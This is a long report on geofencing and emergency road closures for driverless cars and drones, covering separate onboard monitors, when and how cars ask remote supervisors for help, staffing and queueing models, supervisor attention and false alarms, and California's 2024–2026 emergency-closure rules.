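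Each of these stops is a false alarm in the sense used earlier, since the vehicle may be nowhere near a boundary. The software also sends the same emergency-brake signal whether data is missing or the vehicle is about to leave the permitted area. A supervisor who received only that signal would not know which had happened. The supervisor would need to know because a vehicle with missing data can wait for it, while a vehicle about to leave the area may have to turn round.

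Brogeby and Ebbesson suggest that a server could recalculate only the pieces around a changed boundary. That would suit a zone issued at short notice, but they did not test the idea.

### A quarry where permissions change

*Controlling interactions with other systems*, by Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, describes a simulated electric quarry where boundaries and permissions changed constantly. The researchers adapted simulators from Volvo's construction-equipment business, which model the site's crushers, loaders and driverless haulers. Some geofences were fixed, while others moved with a machine, applied only at certain times or depended on a condition. For example, haulers could drive only towards the parking area at the end of the working day, and they could not go to load while a maintenance team was on site.

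In the normal scenario, three haulers need a loading point that has room for one. While the first is loading, the second reaches a sensor at the entrance and requests permission from the server to enter. The server puts it in a queue. When the first hauler has finished, the server sends it out and admits the second, and the third moves up. If a hauler stops slightly off its mark at the loading point, the server sends it out to approach again.

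The researchers also simulated failures. In one scenario, a hauler's brakes fail and it arrives early and too fast. The system closes the surrounding area and orders other haulers out of the way, including any stopped to load. In another, a hauler receives a wrong route, but the fixed geofences still keep it out of restricted places. This safeguard is useful because a no-go zone that relied on the same server message as the route could fail along with it.

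Javed and colleagues do not report the number of runs or any error rates, so their work shows that the rules can operate together but not how reliably. The quarry is also a much easier setting than a city because one company runs it, and that company's server assigns the machines' routes and controls when a hauler may enter the loading point. On Alder Street, by contrast, the fire captain closes the road, the police put out the cones, and the robotaxi company has to learn of both actions.

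### Drone monitors and operator alerts

The idea of a geofence monitor that works separately from the vehicle's main controls owes much to earlier NASA work on drones. In the late 2010s, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues described one such monitor, Safeguard, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Many commercial drones ran the geofence on the autopilot's own computer and sensors, so a single fault could disable both the geofence and the autopilot. Safeguard is a separate box with its own processor and positioning equipment. Its design allows for a second source of position that does not use satellites, because buildings or interference can degrade satellite signals for every receiver on the drone at once.

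Safeguard places two more boundaries in front of the one that the drone must never cross. The closer one is the "terminate" boundary, set at the greatest distance the drone could still travel after its motors lost power. When the drone reaches it, Safeguard can cut the motors. The warning boundary is farther out, at that distance multiplied by an adjustable factor. There, Safeguard signals the pilot or autopilot while there is still time to turn away, which gives a human pilot a chance to act before the system cuts the motors.

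The same arrangement would work for a car, with its stopping distance in place of the drone's fall. At 13 m/s and 3 m/s² of braking, that distance is 28 m. A factor of two would put the warning at 56 m and give a supervisor about two seconds before the car had to brake. Allowing five seconds would require a factor of 3.3. Dill and colleagues list transmission, alert and human response times among the things a designer must include.

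Researchers tested Safeguard's software on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the code and its mathematical specification disagreed about whether a point was inside, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge, where rounding errors are expected. They also flew Safeguard on several drones, including an eight-rotor craft that they flew close to buildings to weaken its satellite reception. In many flights, the terminate signal triggered a landing instead of cutting the motors, to spare the aircraft. They describe the flights but don't give rates of false alarms or missed boundaries.

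Balachandran and colleagues, also at NASA, simulated a pilot inspecting a building surrounded by a keep-out zone, adding random noise to the commands to represent human error. The drone entered the zone in several places without their speed limit but stayed out with it. The result was the same for a zone with a more complicated shape. The simulations left out sensor errors, and a single pair of runs for each shape is too few to establish a failure rate.

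A European Union drone project called GAUSS included geofence software that advises the operator. The software, which Xu (2018) describes in *EU H2020 GAUSS Project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, estimates how soon the drone will reach the next boundary and recommends a new course and speed, or a stop. Xu prefers sounds to visual alerts because people attend to one sound at a time even when they hear several, and rules out text messages during flight as unsafe. Attending to one sound at a time helps an operator with one drone, but it could become a problem for someone who receives alerts from dozens of vehicles. The tests were simulations and measured, among other things, how processing time grew with the size of the buffer around the drone.

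Later work on cars kept parts of this approach. Yu and Scheidegger cite the NASA speed limit as a predecessor but object that formally verified designs of this kind often brake more cautiously than necessary. They also insist that only an onboard safety controller should be able to brake or steer. An outside service may send the controller a boundary or ask it to stop, and the controller checks the request before acting. A remote supervisor in such a system could request a stop but could not override the fence.

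### When the zone itself is missing

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the boundary. This is a sensible way to test how a vehicle behaves near a known line, because the tester can tell exactly when the vehicle has crossed it, but the results cannot account for errors in the line itself. In the CARLA tests, a scenario counted as safe if the car stayed inside the polygon, so driving down a street that the fire brigade had just closed would have counted as safe if the polygon covered that street.

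Yu and Scheidegger mention a successful trial on a real road in which an automated vehicle used broadcast traveller messages to drive around a construction site. Because the messages told the vehicle about the site, the trial tested its response to an already reported closure and may not show how it would handle an unreported one.

Dill and colleagues treat the quality of the boundary data as a separate requirement. They borrow definitions from airliner navigation databases, including timeliness (confidence that the data applies to the period of use) and completeness (confidence that all the necessary data is present). Safeguard receives its zones before take-off, so its operators can check them in advance. Measuring completeness in city traffic would require comparing a fleet's zones with an independent record of closures, such as fire dispatch logs and roadworks permits, and noting how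 long each closure took to reach the cars.

Some invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a fleet's data includes 80 of every 100 closures its cars meet, and the controller keeps the cars out of 96% of the closures in the data but none of the others. The cars would then stay out of about 77 closures in 100. A perfect controller would raise that to 80, while complete data with the existing controller would raise it to 96.

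## Calling a supervisor: models and experiments

A fleet with incomplete zone data will sometimes send a car up to a closure that isn't on any map. The car's software may, for example, detect four cones across part of Third Avenue but be unable to tell which side is closed. It can act on its best guess or ask a person, who may judge better but takes time to answer.

### When to ask

The car should ask if the expected harm that a better judgment would avoid is greater than the cost of waiting plus the cost of the supervisor's time. Let p be the chance that the car's own choice is wrong, q the chance that the choice is still wrong after the supervisor answers, and H the harm from a wrong choice. Let w be the cost of each second of waiting, t the number of seconds and s the cost of the supervisor's time. The car should ask when

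(p − q)·H > w·t + s.

In an invented example, driving over the hose would do $5,000 of harm. The car has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly and the supervisor a 2% chance, so asking avoids $400 of expected harm. The stopped car costs other road users $1 a second, and the supervisor's time costs $1. If the answer takes 20 seconds, asking costs $21 and is clearly worthwhile. If it takes ten minutes, asking costs $601, which is more than the expected harm it avoids, so the car should do something else.

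The rule depends on how much better the supervisor's judgment is, so the car's doubt alone is not enough to justify a request. If smoke hides the street from every camera, the car may be very unsure, but a person looking at the same pictures may do no better, so p − q is close to zero. The rule also does not help when the car is confidently wrong, because its software will estimate p as near zero and send no request.

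While the car is still driving towards the cones, w is zero, so an early request takes only a few seconds of an agent's time. Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars may ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

In some cases no human could respond in time. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* describes a workshop in which air traffic controllers discussed how to keep drones away from a low-flying ambulance helicopter that might not land at the hospital as planned. They considered a fixed temporary geofence and one that moved with the helicopter. They concluded that if the human operator would not have time to react, the response had to be automatic or delegated.

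### While the car waits

How the car drives while waiting for an answer determines the consequences of each second of delay, and it can matter as much as the question put to the supervisor. With the braking, delay and position error from the earlier warning-distance formula, a car travelling at 13 m/s and 80 m from the cones can hold that speed for only 3.3 seconds before it has to brake to a stop. If it slows to 5 m/s immediately, the supervisor has about 12 seconds to answer, and the trip takes about seven seconds longer.

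If the car stops somewhere harmless, the supervisor can take as long as needed. A car stopped across Third Avenue may block the next fire engine, and one stopped in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. Leaving by a side street requires a detour but removes the need to ask the supervisor. Continuing is sometimes the least bad choice, for example when the car is in a tunnel and the alarm is probably false.

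The car also needs a plan for when no supervisor answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a rule that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety. The truck would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, offers a way to plan such choices in advance, using a network of states in which some steps raise the risk (endangerments) and others lower it (mitigations). A safe state is one whose risk is below a set budget. Sending a request does not count as a mitigation, because the car stays in the same state, or enters a worse one, until it moves or somebody answers. The networks grow quickly. Ten hazards, including a sensor fault and low fuel, gave 7,128 states and 51,984 steps between them, although only 112 states and 372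 steps remained when Gleirscher counted just the direct ways into danger.

### What the supervisor has to judge

Suppose the software notices the problem late, and the car stops 15 m past the cones, among the fire crew. The supervisor has to compare the dangers of leaving the car there, driving on and backing out. The safest choice depends on who is in the zone and where they are. If a firefighter is kneeling behind the car, reversing is the worst option, but if another engine will need the lane in a minute, staying may be. The supervisor therefore needs to know how long the car can safely stay and how certain it is that the car is inside the zone at all.

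*Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles* (Chia, 2025) develops a "predicted risk number" that compares the dangers in a car's camera image with what the car is doing about them. The calculation needs no human, and Chia tested it in real traffic with pedestrians and other vehicles. Roadside cameras in the same project warn cars about hazards they have not yet reached. A number like this could help a control room decide which car to look at first, but a supervisor choosing between staying and reversing needs a risk estimate for each option.

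The supervisor's condition also affects the risk. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a framework for cars with a human driver in which the driver and the automation each have a deficit between 0 (fully able to drive) and 1 (unable to contribute). For surroundings of a given difficulty, they add the two deficits and subtract 1. If the automation's deficit is 0.7 and a drowsy driver's is 0.5, the result is 0.2. A positive result means that the two together cannot do the whole job, and the car should make a safety stop. The same reasoning could apply to a tired remote supervisor, but Halin and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these quantities or calculate risk from them.

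Psychologists call a person's grasp of a changing scene situational awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies Mica Endsley's standard three-level model to remote staff. The person must perceive what is relevant (a hose), understand what it means (the crew is using this lane) and predict what will happen next (a firefighter will step out to move the hose). Each level depends on the one before. A remote worker sees only what the cameras capture and the network delivers, with a delay. The paper cites earlier work in which people watching by video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

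Transmission accounts for little of the delay. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Understanding the scene takes longer. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, allows a pilot five seconds to take in the situation before about 33 seconds of manual control, based on timings from three pilot studies. In *Beyond safety drivers* (2020), Hampshire, Bao and colleagues conclude that asking one remote driver to step in is not viable when a sudden event could end in a collision. They suggest that software could predict such events 10 to 30 seconds ahead and have several people respond to simulations of them in advance, but this does not help if nobody has thought to simulate a hose.

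Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020), in *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, distinguish four directions of communication: human to drone, drone to human, drone to drone and human to human. Their earlier work on DroneResponse, a system for emergency crews, focused on drone-to-human messages that support situational awareness. The failure on Alder Street began with human-to-human communication, because nobody told the dispatcher about the hose.

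Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also worked on what the human on the loop needs from the drones, in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020, with Steghöfer) and *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). An explanation such as "stopped for cones, left lane probably open" could save a supervisor from guessing why a vehicle has halted. But in a fleet that sends 1,000 requests an hour, ten extra seconds of reading for each would occupy almost three more people.

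### A yes/no prompt or an open view

A control room can give the supervisor a narrow question or a view of the whole scene. May Mobility told Senator Markey that its remote agents can approve a choice the vehicle proposes or suggest one themselves. At Waymo, the agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding cars through simulated motorway roadworks. Depending on the trial, participants chose from paths the software offered, clicked a series of points or drew a path with the mouse. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote control. In each trial, one to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through.

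| Method | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) | Deviation from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 6.1 | 82 | 290 |
| Clicking points | 8.0 | 65 | 471 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58 | 570 |

The last column adds up each car's distance from the middle of a lane, sampled ten times a second, so a lower figure is better. Choosing an offered path also left stopped cars unattended for the least time. Drawing led to the most missed requests, and the gap widened sharply with four cars. Choosing paths did better partly because it took less work. At the initial zoom level, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a car through by choosing paths, seven by clicking and ten by drawing.

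These results favour prompts, as long as the software offers good options. Colley and colleagues did not measure how often people would accept a bad one. A prompt also directs attention to what the software has already noticed. The worker who answered the question about Third Avenue was looking for the lane that the cones closed, and had not been asked about the hose. People can also get a short question wrong. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus and the car acted on the answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

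An open view gives the supervisor a chance to notice something else. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to watch eight driving videos from motorways, A-roads, residential streets and country roads. When each video stopped, the participants described in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers avoided fixed questions so that they could learn what people see in a remote scene without steering their answers. A control room could use this method for its hardest cases, though free description is slow.

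Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. A yes/no prompt nominally gives the supervisor direct control, but if the supervisor approves nearly everything, safety depends on the software. A reasonable compromise is to draw the offered paths over the live picture, include "none of these" among the answers, and let the supervisor open the full view before replying.

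### A queue of cars

The escalation rule includes the waiting time t, which depends on how many other cars have requests pending. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the fleet generates 30,000 seconds of work an hour. That is enough to keep 8.3 people busy, so 12 supervisors can handle the average load. If the requests are independent and the answer times vary randomly around 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1.4 seconds, and roughly 18% of requests have to wait.

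If requests rose tenfold, to about 167 a minute, answering them as they arrived would keep 83 people busy. Twelve people can answer only 24 a minute, so after ten minutes about 1,430 requests would be waiting, and a new request would wait about an hour.

That queue holds more requests than the fleet has vehicles, because the calculation assumes that a waiting car keeps sending new requests. If each car sends one request and then waits, nearly 700 of the 1,000 cars have an unanswered request after ten minutes. Once the surge ends, the 12 supervisors need almost another hour to clear the backlog. In practice some cars would solve their own problems while they waited, which would shorten the queue.

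Staffing models usually assume that requests for help arrive independently, which is reasonable when the causes are double-parked vans and dropped mattresses. In an emergency, one event produces many requests. A power cut darkens hundreds of traffic lights at once, as in San Francisco in December 2025, and a fire puts the same unfamiliar cones in front of every car on that route. Cars that stop to request help block the cars behind them, which may then request help too. These requests are probably also harder than usual, so each takes longer to resolve while the queue grows.

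Hampshire and colleagues estimated how many remote drivers American cities would need if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. They assumed one request per 11,000 miles and ten minutes of help each time. With ordinary random arrivals, New York would need 103 remote drivers at peak times and Phoenix 43. With "highly bursty" arrivals, they would need 122 and 54, increases of 18% and 26%. An operator that increased its staff by a quarter could handle these bursts but not a tenfold surge.

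A larger fleet normally needs fewer spare staff per car, because independent requests average out. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied requests that arrive in large batches, which they also expect in disasters. As the batches and the staff grow together, the queue behaves like water behind a dam, rising suddenly with each inflow and then draining. If 200 cars send requests at the same moment, 12 supervisors need more than eight minutes to reach the last one, even after a quiet hour.

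These sums are hard to apply to a real company. Waymo's 70 or so agents could answer 8,400 half-minute requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of its 3,000 vehicles. But Waymo sends each request only to an agent with the right certification, so the 70 do not form a single pool. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often its remote staff intervene.

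Sharing a supervisor's answer among cars can help more than adding staff. If 200 cars are about to request help with the same cones, one supervisor can answer the first request and turn the answer into a geofence for the rest. This takes perhaps a minute instead of 100 minutes of combined work, but a mistake in that answer would affect all 200 cars.

### How many vehicles per person

Robotics researchers put the staffing question the other way round and ask how many machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines as

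fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long the person spends on the robot each time. In the imaginary fleet, each car needs 30 seconds of attention an hour, so NT is 3,570 seconds and the fan-out is 120.

Dividing a fleet of 1,000 cars by 120 gives 8.3 supervisors, the same figure as before. At that ratio the supervisors would always be busy, and because requests arrive at random, the queue would keep growing. Fan-out is therefore the maximum number of cars per supervisor, and a workable number has to be some way below it. With 12 supervisors, each has 83 cars. In the tenfold surge, each car needs attention every six minutes and the fan-out falls to 12.

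Estimates from other tasks vary widely. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises work by Olsen and Wood, who found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search and thought this number depended heavily on the task. In *FleetScape*, each drone averages 263 seconds between the interactions it needs, and the timings for the different interactions imply a fan-out of 9 to 12.

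Remote driving requires far more attention than answering questions. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses rose steeply when each remote driver covered more than about 1.7 trucks (fewer than 0.6 drivers per truck). A company that switched its assistants to remote driving in an emergency could need many times as many people.

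The formula's main weakness is that it uses averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy one shared operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the object, but adds that such averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. An operator who is idle for two-thirds of the day can still receive three calls at once. Fan-out also treats all machines as alike, although one car at a fire scene may need a supervisor's full attention for ten minutes.

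The formula also omits the time a supervisor needs to switch between cars, unless the researcher counts it in the interaction time. A supervisor who has just dealt with a car in Phoenix has to form a new picture of the street if the next request comes from San Francisco. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, mean workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four.

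### Attention, trust and false alarms

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vibrating vest could improve a supervisor's awareness of hazards. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University each monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles approached at 15 m/s. They watched four camera feeds, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or had both. They then reported the number, direction and order of the hazards, and rated their own awareness and workload.

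For the car, the mean awareness score was 21.3 with cameras alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. For the drone, the scores were 16.0, 21.5 and 21.5. Workload was higher for the drone but did not differ significantly between displays.

Oddly, people with their screens switched off felt more aware than people with four camera views. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this kind of questionnaire were more closely associated with confidence than with accurate knowledge, so the vest may have raised people's confidence without improving their knowledge. The vest also received the location of every hazard from the simulator, and it could not have warned anyone about a closure that the software had missed.

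A one-second sound announced each hazard after about ten seconds of uneventful travel, so the experiment could not test vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Hampshire and colleagues cite research in which vigilance under stress led to slower and less accurate responses. They also mention the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver inside was not watching the road.

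Loss of vigilance is a greater risk for staff who monitor a fleet than for assistants who only answer requests, because assistants know to look when a request arrives. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier trial, the HAVOC project, whose task was closer to monitoring. In it, 15 people watched over ten automated trucks and had to help in five events. Their comments were mostly about information, as they wanted an all-round view and were unsure when a truck could take over again.

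Supervisors can also trust a machine too much and accept its suggestions without checking them properly, a tendency called automation bias. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) describes an experiment with people in the driving seat of a simulated automated car that came upon stopped cars. Two versions of the system, designed to give drivers low or high situational awareness, both raised trust above that of a control group. Drivers with the high-awareness version waited 9.9 seconds on average before taking over, compared with 8.0 seconds for the low-awareness version, and got closer to the stopped car.

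Those drivers may have relied too heavily on the car, or they may have understood the situation well enough to know that they had time. The experiment did not involve remote staff either. Researchers could test for over-reliance more directly by planting wrong suggestions among good ones and counting how many of the wrong ones supervisors accept. The planted errors would have to be rare, because people check more carefully when they expect mistakes.

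False alarms can lead supervisors to ignore the system. Suppose a fleet's software makes 100,000 checks near no-go zones in a day, and 20 of them involve a real violation. It detects 19 of the 20 and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. The supervisors receive about 1,019 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false, so a supervisor who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time. Reviewing all the alerts at 30 seconds each would take about eight and a half hours of work.

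*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes an experiment in which fifteen licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which limited their view. The alarm was genuine in some runs and false in others, and a car was sometimes coming in the other lane. The researchers measured awareness through questions asked while the simulation was paused, self-ratings and driving performance. This design can distinguish drivers who understand the scene from those who merely obey the alarm. Researchers would need much longer sessions to find out whether people stop responding after hundreds of false alarms.

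Designers can make less urgent alerts less intrusive. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a display designed to prevent alert fatigue. It turns yellow as a score approaches a threshold, chimes once when the score passes it, and flashes if the score stays above it for more than ten seconds. The drone's supervisor can also move the threshold, which is convenient but risky in a control room, because a supervisor tired of chimes could set it too high to catch a real violation.

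### From the laboratory to the control room

Most participants in these experiments were young, and many were new to the task. Remote staff have more preparation. Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request and retrain every six months, and Aurora's specialists go through coursework, shadowing and supervised practice. Trained staff would probably handle the controls better than Colley's participants did, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often staff would miss requests.

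The results for attention may be too optimistic because participants knew that something was about to happen. In the roadworks study, the help requests began as soon as the trial did, and the simulation had no transmission delay. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row, with breaks away from their desks. An event-packed session of 80 minutes or two hours gives little idea of how someone will respond at four in the morning to the only serious alert of the week.

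*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which participants drove full-scale vehicles remotely around an obstacle course three times, with a different view each time. The course included a tight turn between cones, and the pavement and light varied as they do on a real street. But the other vehicles were parked outside the course, and steering between cones doesn't test whether a remote driver can tell what the cones mean.

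Companies already hold much of the evidence that these experiments lack. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and Aurora records its sessions under each specialist's user name. The companies could use these records to compare answer times and errors between the first and last hours of a shift, or between a quiet night and a blackout.

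## Emergency closures: the rules and the fleet records

Since July 2026, a fire captain in California has been able to send a robotaxi company a message that requires it to direct its whole fleet away from a street. The power comes from section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature passed in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, according to the California State Assembly. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added detailed operating rules in April 2026. The published fleet records are mostly counts of cars that stopped and rarely include cars that entered a closed area, so it is hard to tell how well these rules keep cars out of emergencies.

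### Sending the message

Under the statute, as given in FindLaw's text, any "emergency response official" can send a message. The term includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders. On Alder Street, the fire captain, the dispatcher and the officer who put out the cones could each have sent one. If the officer had sent a message naming Third Avenue, the company would have learned about the part of the closure that the dispatcher missed.

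An emergency is a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. This includes a restaurant fire but not a street fair, and probably not a freeway lane closed overnight for scheduled repairs, so companies have to learn about planned closures in other ways. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial service, partly covers planned closures. A manufacturer must certify that it has a process for continually updating its maps as streets change, and the process must consider reliable public information "when appropriate". The rules set no deadline for adding a new closure to the map.

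Besides the location, the message must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official may extend it. The statute sets no maximum duration and has no procedure for ending an area early, and the DMV's rules keep the area in place for the whole initial period. If the crew on Alder Street finishes 40 minutes into the two-hour closure, the block stays closed to robotaxis for another 80 minutes. It is more dangerous if the fire outlasts the two hours and nobody remembers to extend the area, because the restriction then lapses while the hose is still on the road.

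An agency may have to wait before it can use the system, because the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to send messages. An agency that gave notice on 1 July might have waited until mid-August. The exchange does let the company check in advance who is entitled to send messages, which would be hard to do in the two minutes it has during an emergency. But the statute creates no shared channel, and an official may have to contact every company whose cars use the street. By the California State Assembly's count, six companies had received California permits for driverless testing by June 2026.

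### Two minutes to direct the fleet

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a California DMV press release, describes a duty to "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which a reader could take as a deadline for the cars.

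In two minutes, a car travelling at 13 m/s covers 1,560 m and a truck travelling at 29 m/s covers almost 3.5 km. The robotaxi in the Alder Street example was a quarter of a mile away, so at 13 m/s it would have reached the block about 31 seconds after the message arrived. The company could have spent another minute drawing the polygon and still issued its direction on time, but the car could already have been on the block with the fire engines.

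In its press release, the DMV goes further than the statute by stating that cars may not enter the area, that any car already inside must leave, and that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars do not comply, depending on the circumstances. The department therefore seems to intend to judge what the cars do as well as when the company sends its instruction, but it has not set a deadline in minutes for the cars either.

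There is a reasonable case for leaving the exit time open. A car blocked in by fire engines may have to wait, and a strict deadline could lead a company to drive it past firefighters when it would be safer parked. The case is weaker for cars still outside the zone. A rule that no car may enter more than, say, three minutes after the message would be easy to check from position logs, and it would not force anyone to drive through a fire scene.

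The two minutes begin when the manufacturer receives the message. Officials may use any commonly available means of communication, which presumably includes the telephone. The manufacturer has arguably not received a call until someone answers it, so a slow answer could delay the geofencing.

### Thirty seconds to reach a person

Section 38751 requires the company to run a free emergency phone line whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads, and to answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a voice link through which a nearby official can reach a remote person within 30 seconds. Whoever answers the phone line or voice link must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

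Talking to the remote worker is most useful once a car is already inside a closed area. A firefighter beside the car can see a hose that isn't on the map and that the cameras may not show, and can tell the remote worker which way to send the car.

Some of these duties do not apply to trucks. The table compares light vehicles with commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more that do not carry passengers. In both cases, nobody aboard is operating the vehicle.

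| Duty | Light vehicles | Heavy commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the fleet within two minutes of a message | Yes | Yes |
| Certify to the DMV that the company will do so | Yes | No |
| Answer the emergency phone line within 30 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Fit a voice link that reaches a person within 30 seconds | Yes | No |
| Give emergency crews access to any manual override | Yes | No |

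The second row comes from the DMV's rules and the others from the statute. The statute bars the DMV from renewing a permit or approving a larger operational design domain (ODD) unless the manufacturer certifies that it meets the communication and override duties. That certificate does not cover geofencing. The DMV's rules add a geofencing certificate, but only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so a truck company must obey a geofencing message without having to certify that it can.

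Trucks may also find it harder to leave a closed block. A robotaxi could take the nearest side street, but a truck might have to stop first. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* limits driverless trucks to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight, and keeps them off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. If an emergency forces a detour, a remote assistant or remote driver must follow the directions of first responders and traffic control staff. If the detour might break a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks the route. A consumer map such as Google Maps is not enough for this check.

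### What the April 2026 rules add

A company that applies for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, must certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the ODD it has disclosed. This requires a keep-in geofence, which does not keep cars off a street inside the ODD, such as Alder. The certificate also covers only the design, and a car whose position estimate is 50 m off could leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside.

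The company must also list conditions, such as construction zones, in which its vehicles cannot drive themselves reliably or at all, and describe how a vehicle will react if it encounters one. If a company lists construction zones, each one becomes a no-go zone that the car must recognise on its own, often from cones alone.

Remote assistants need a driving licence, and a certificate for each type of request they answer. The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence is acceptable, so companies can use assistants based abroad. An assistant must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and hold it there, and must follow instructions from first responders. The company has to tell the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available.

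The rules require that a firefighter be able to reach a person within 30 seconds, but they set no maximum wait for a car's request to an assistant. They also set no minimum number of assistants and no limit on assistants' working hours, although remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period.

The DMV also gained new ways to restrict a fleet. Under its 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews in San Francisco in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now reduce the number of cars in an area, remove a place, road type or weather condition from the ODD, shorten operating hours or require a person in the vehicle. If it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish, it can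 impose a restriction at once. The DMV has used its powers to bar Waymo from state freeways, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

A restriction on a road type works as a very large stored no-go zone. It is much easier to enforce than a two-hour closure of one block, because the company has time to draw it carefully and its boundary rarely changes.

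Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations, monthly for driverless testing and quarterly for commercial service. An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Each report covers where the vehicle stopped, for how long, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. The report form has no field for avoidance areas. The California State Assembly observes that immobilisations had become common, though the DMV had known of them only from social media and news reports.

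Texas has lighter rules. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025 and enforced since 2026, a company needs authorisation from the Texas DMV to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must also give the state a plan that explains how first responders can contact its staff and move a vehicle. The DMV can restrict or suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The law has no counterpart to California's geofencing message, so a fire captain in Austin who wants robotaxis kept off a block depends on the company's cooperation. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

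### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. No official had closed the area to robotaxis, and section 38751 was not yet in force, so the stranded cars did not violate a no-go zone. But the outage provides the best public record of how a large fleet and its human staff cope when one event affects hundreds of cars.

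According to the timeline Waymo gave the state's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began bringing some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Requests to remote assistants surged at about 5 p.m. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

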